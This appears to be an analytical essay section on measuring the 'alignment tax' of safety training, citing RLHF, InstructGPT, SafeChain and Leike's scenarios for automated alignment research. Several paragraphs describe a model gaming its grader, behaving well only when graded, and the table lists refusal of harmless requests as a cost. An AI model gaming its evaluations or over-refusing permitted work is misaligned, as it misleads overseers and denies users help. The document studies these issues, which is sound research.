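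The early experiments made it less likely that RLHF badly damages models, and any method built on RLHF would probably have inherited such damage. They don't show how many more resources the rest of the method would need. For instance, if two models have to argue over every answer before a person can judge it, training needs more computing power and more of the judge's time. Some methods might also need the extra checks whenever the model is in use, which would make every answer more expensive.

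Leike takes a similar view in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He expects developers to need AI-assisted evaluation once models do hard tasks that humans struggle to assess, and he wrote that the infrastructure for it was still in development. He also suggests counting the alignment research community's whole effort as part of the development tax on artificial general intelligence. If researchers find a solution that works at any scale, they only have to find it once, and he would not count that effort toward the tax on present systems because those systems don't need the solution.

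AI graders are now common in safety training. *SAVeR²* used GPT-4o to grade the models' responses, following guidelines that another model had written for each prompt. It is much easier to recognise whether a response to a harmful prompt is safe than to judge a new research result, so the low tax in that study doesn't carry over to the harder case.

### How much alignment the tax paid for

A measured alignment tax means little without a description of how aligned the model became. A developer could reach a tax of zero by doing nothing to align a model, and nearly zero by training it to refuse a few well-known harmful requests.

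InstructGPT was only partly aligned. It was more truthful than GPT-3 and made up fewer facts. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but was no better than GPT-3 without that request. It was not significantly less biased, and when a prompt asked it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues reported these results alongside the benchmark losses, so readers could see how much alignment had improved, which a low tax alone would not have shown.

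One way to state cost and benefit together is to divide one by the other. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, do this for changes in the values that a model expresses. When a developer trains or prompts a model to put more weight on security, for example, its judgments about tradition or pleasure may shift too. Their measure is

side effect per unit of alignment = average shift in another value / |gain in the target value|

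They found that methods with similar gains on the target could have quite different side effects. They measured shifts in values, not lost abilities, but a performance tax can also be divided by the gain on the target. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning by 30.9 points and harmful answers by 59.6 points, a loss of 0.52 points of reasoning for each point of safety. SafeChain lowered reasoning by 7.1 points and harmful answers by 29.6, a loss of 0.24.

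SafeChain looks better by this ratio, but the model it trained still answered 31 percent of the questions harmfully. If a developer needs that figure below 1 percent, a ratio measured halfway there is not much help, because the second half of the reduction may lower capability far more than the first. The ratio also doesn't work when a method fails to reduce harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and raised the share of harmful answers by one point.

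Dividing by a measured gain assumes that the measurement reflects alignment, but a trained model may instead have learned to produce what its grader rewards. *SAVeR²* warns of this risk when developers train a reasoning model on a single safety score for its whole response. The model can then learn to raise the score without becoming safe, so the score is no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour.

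A model that only tries to score well when graded could do well on benchmarks, get high ratings from people and pass safety tests, since all of these are forms of grading. Its measured tax would be low and its measured alignment high, but neither result would show how it behaves when no one is grading. The early measures also can't show whether the tax would be higher for a model that really tries to do what its developers want. Interpreting a low measured tax therefore requires independent evidence about what the model learned.

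### Trends across a few model sizes

RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of Anthropic's small models and raised those of its large ones, with the change somewhere around 10 billion parameters. That early trend was encouraging, but under plain PPO, InstructGPT's drops in score on some tests grew with model size. Neither pattern has to continue in models far larger than the ones tested.

*SAVeR²* covers a wider range of sizes and shows no clear trend. On MMLU, the exam that DeepMind also used, scores fell by 1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, rose by 1.8 at 7 billion, and fell by 3.1 at 14 billion and 1.3 at 671 billion. The amount of training data also differed, from 1,000 examples for the smallest model to 15,000 for the largest, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

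A change in how developers train models may break a trend sooner than a change in size. The models of 2021 answered directly, but developers later began training models to reason at length, and this new stage undid some of the safety from earlier training. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17 to 60 percent. The number of parameters did not change, so a trend fitted to the model sizes of 2021 could not have predicted the increase. The developer then had to align the model again, incurring the alignment tax a second time.

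Bai and colleagues expected the good trend to last partly because larger models learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less when they do, so they should be able to learn alignment without losing other skills. That is a better reason than the data points themselves, and later work with mixed training tasks fits it fairly well. The argument applies best to skills that a developer can describe and reward, and it does not rule out a model also learning to please its grader.

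### The case for a negative tax

The industry's history supports the optimists. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their results were good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique", and companies did adopt it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that the best outcome is a method that makes systems both safer and more capable, because companies would use it even if they cared nothing about safety. It claims that RLHF was such a method, and that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model.

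The essay's other main example is OpenAI's o1, which was new at the time. The essay credits a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer, and notes that o1 did about four times better on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In *Safety Tax*, however, the share of harmful answers rose after reasoning training, which shows that reasoning alone does not bring safety. The essay also expresses hope for systems with something like empathy built into their design, but calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic".

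A comment on the essay explains why a negative tax in today's experiments could coexist with a large positive one later. It distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work might make every chatbot better while a safe transformative system still took three years longer to build than a dangerous one. InstructGPT's win rates are evidence only about the average effect on usefulness. The essay's response accepts the distinction and argues that a method which was both safe enough and useful enough would still close the gap in difficulty.

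Another commenter objects that a gain in ability is only a bonus if the same money could not have bought a larger one. If a company could gain 5 points by spending a sum on alignment, or 8 by spending it on other training, choosing alignment leaves its model 3 points below what it could have reached. This test is stricter than any the early studies applied. It is also hard to run, because it requires knowing the best alternative use of the money. Ouyang and colleagues came closest when they argued that RLHF helped customers more than making the model a hundred times larger.

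The optimistic case is strong for the products of the past few years and much weaker for transformative AI. It gives a good reason to look for methods with a negative tax. Some researchers rule out a negative tax by definition. *SAVeR²*, for example, counts any gain as a tax of zero.

### A large tax on automated alignment research

Developers hope to use advanced AI for alignment research, one of its most important uses, and performance taxes might matter less there. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for this work. The system would not be competing for customers, and developers should share the results freely because everyone benefits from them, so it does not matter much if an unaligned system could do the work more cheaply.

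His first scenario assumes that each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1 percent of the new system's development budget without any tax, a tax of 1,000 percent makes it 11 times as expensive:

1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

Most developers could afford that. A cost a hundred times higher would equal the whole development budget, which is much harder to justify unless the work started out cheaper. Leike adds that the arithmetic holds only if the tax stays about the same across generations. If each generation's researcher were also half as efficient as the one before, the cost would be 32 times higher after five generations.

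In his second scenario, researchers need to find a single solution that works for all later systems. If finding it costs X dollars after tax and humanity can raise Y dollars in time, all that matters is whether Y is greater than X. Unless the two are close, a higher tax only makes the project more expensive.

The argument depends on extra computing power making up for lost ability. If a model produces a good research idea once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one good idea, but someone still has to recognise it among the rest. More attempts don't help if the model never produces one. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful. If aligning a model took away this kind of judgment, the tax could not be measured as a multiple of computing power.

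Leike notes that time is the other limit. If alignment research falls behind progress in AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or stop, which he considers a very difficult coordination problem. A 100-fold tax is easier to bear if the developer can run the extra attempts in parallel than if each one has to wait for the last.

### Which costs each measure could detect

The table applies these arguments to the measures of 2020 to 2022. Most entries for the parameter equivalent match those for benchmarks, because here it is calculated from a benchmark score. The last column covers records of training compute, human labour and time. "In part" means that a measure could detect a large cost of that kind, or some forms of it, but could easily miss others.

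| Cost | Benchmark difference | Win rate | Parameter equivalent | Compute, labour and time records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on short tasks with known answers | Could detect | In part | Could detect | Could not |
| Refusal of harmless requests | In part | In part | In part | Could not |
| Failure on long autonomous tasks | In part | Could not | In part | Could not |
| Poorer judgment in research or strategy | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not |
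| More computation for each answer | Could not | Could not | Could not | In part |
| Compute and labour needed for alignment | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could detect |
| Falling behind a rival because of delay | Could not | Could not | Could not | In part |
| Price of alignment methods not yet in use | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not |
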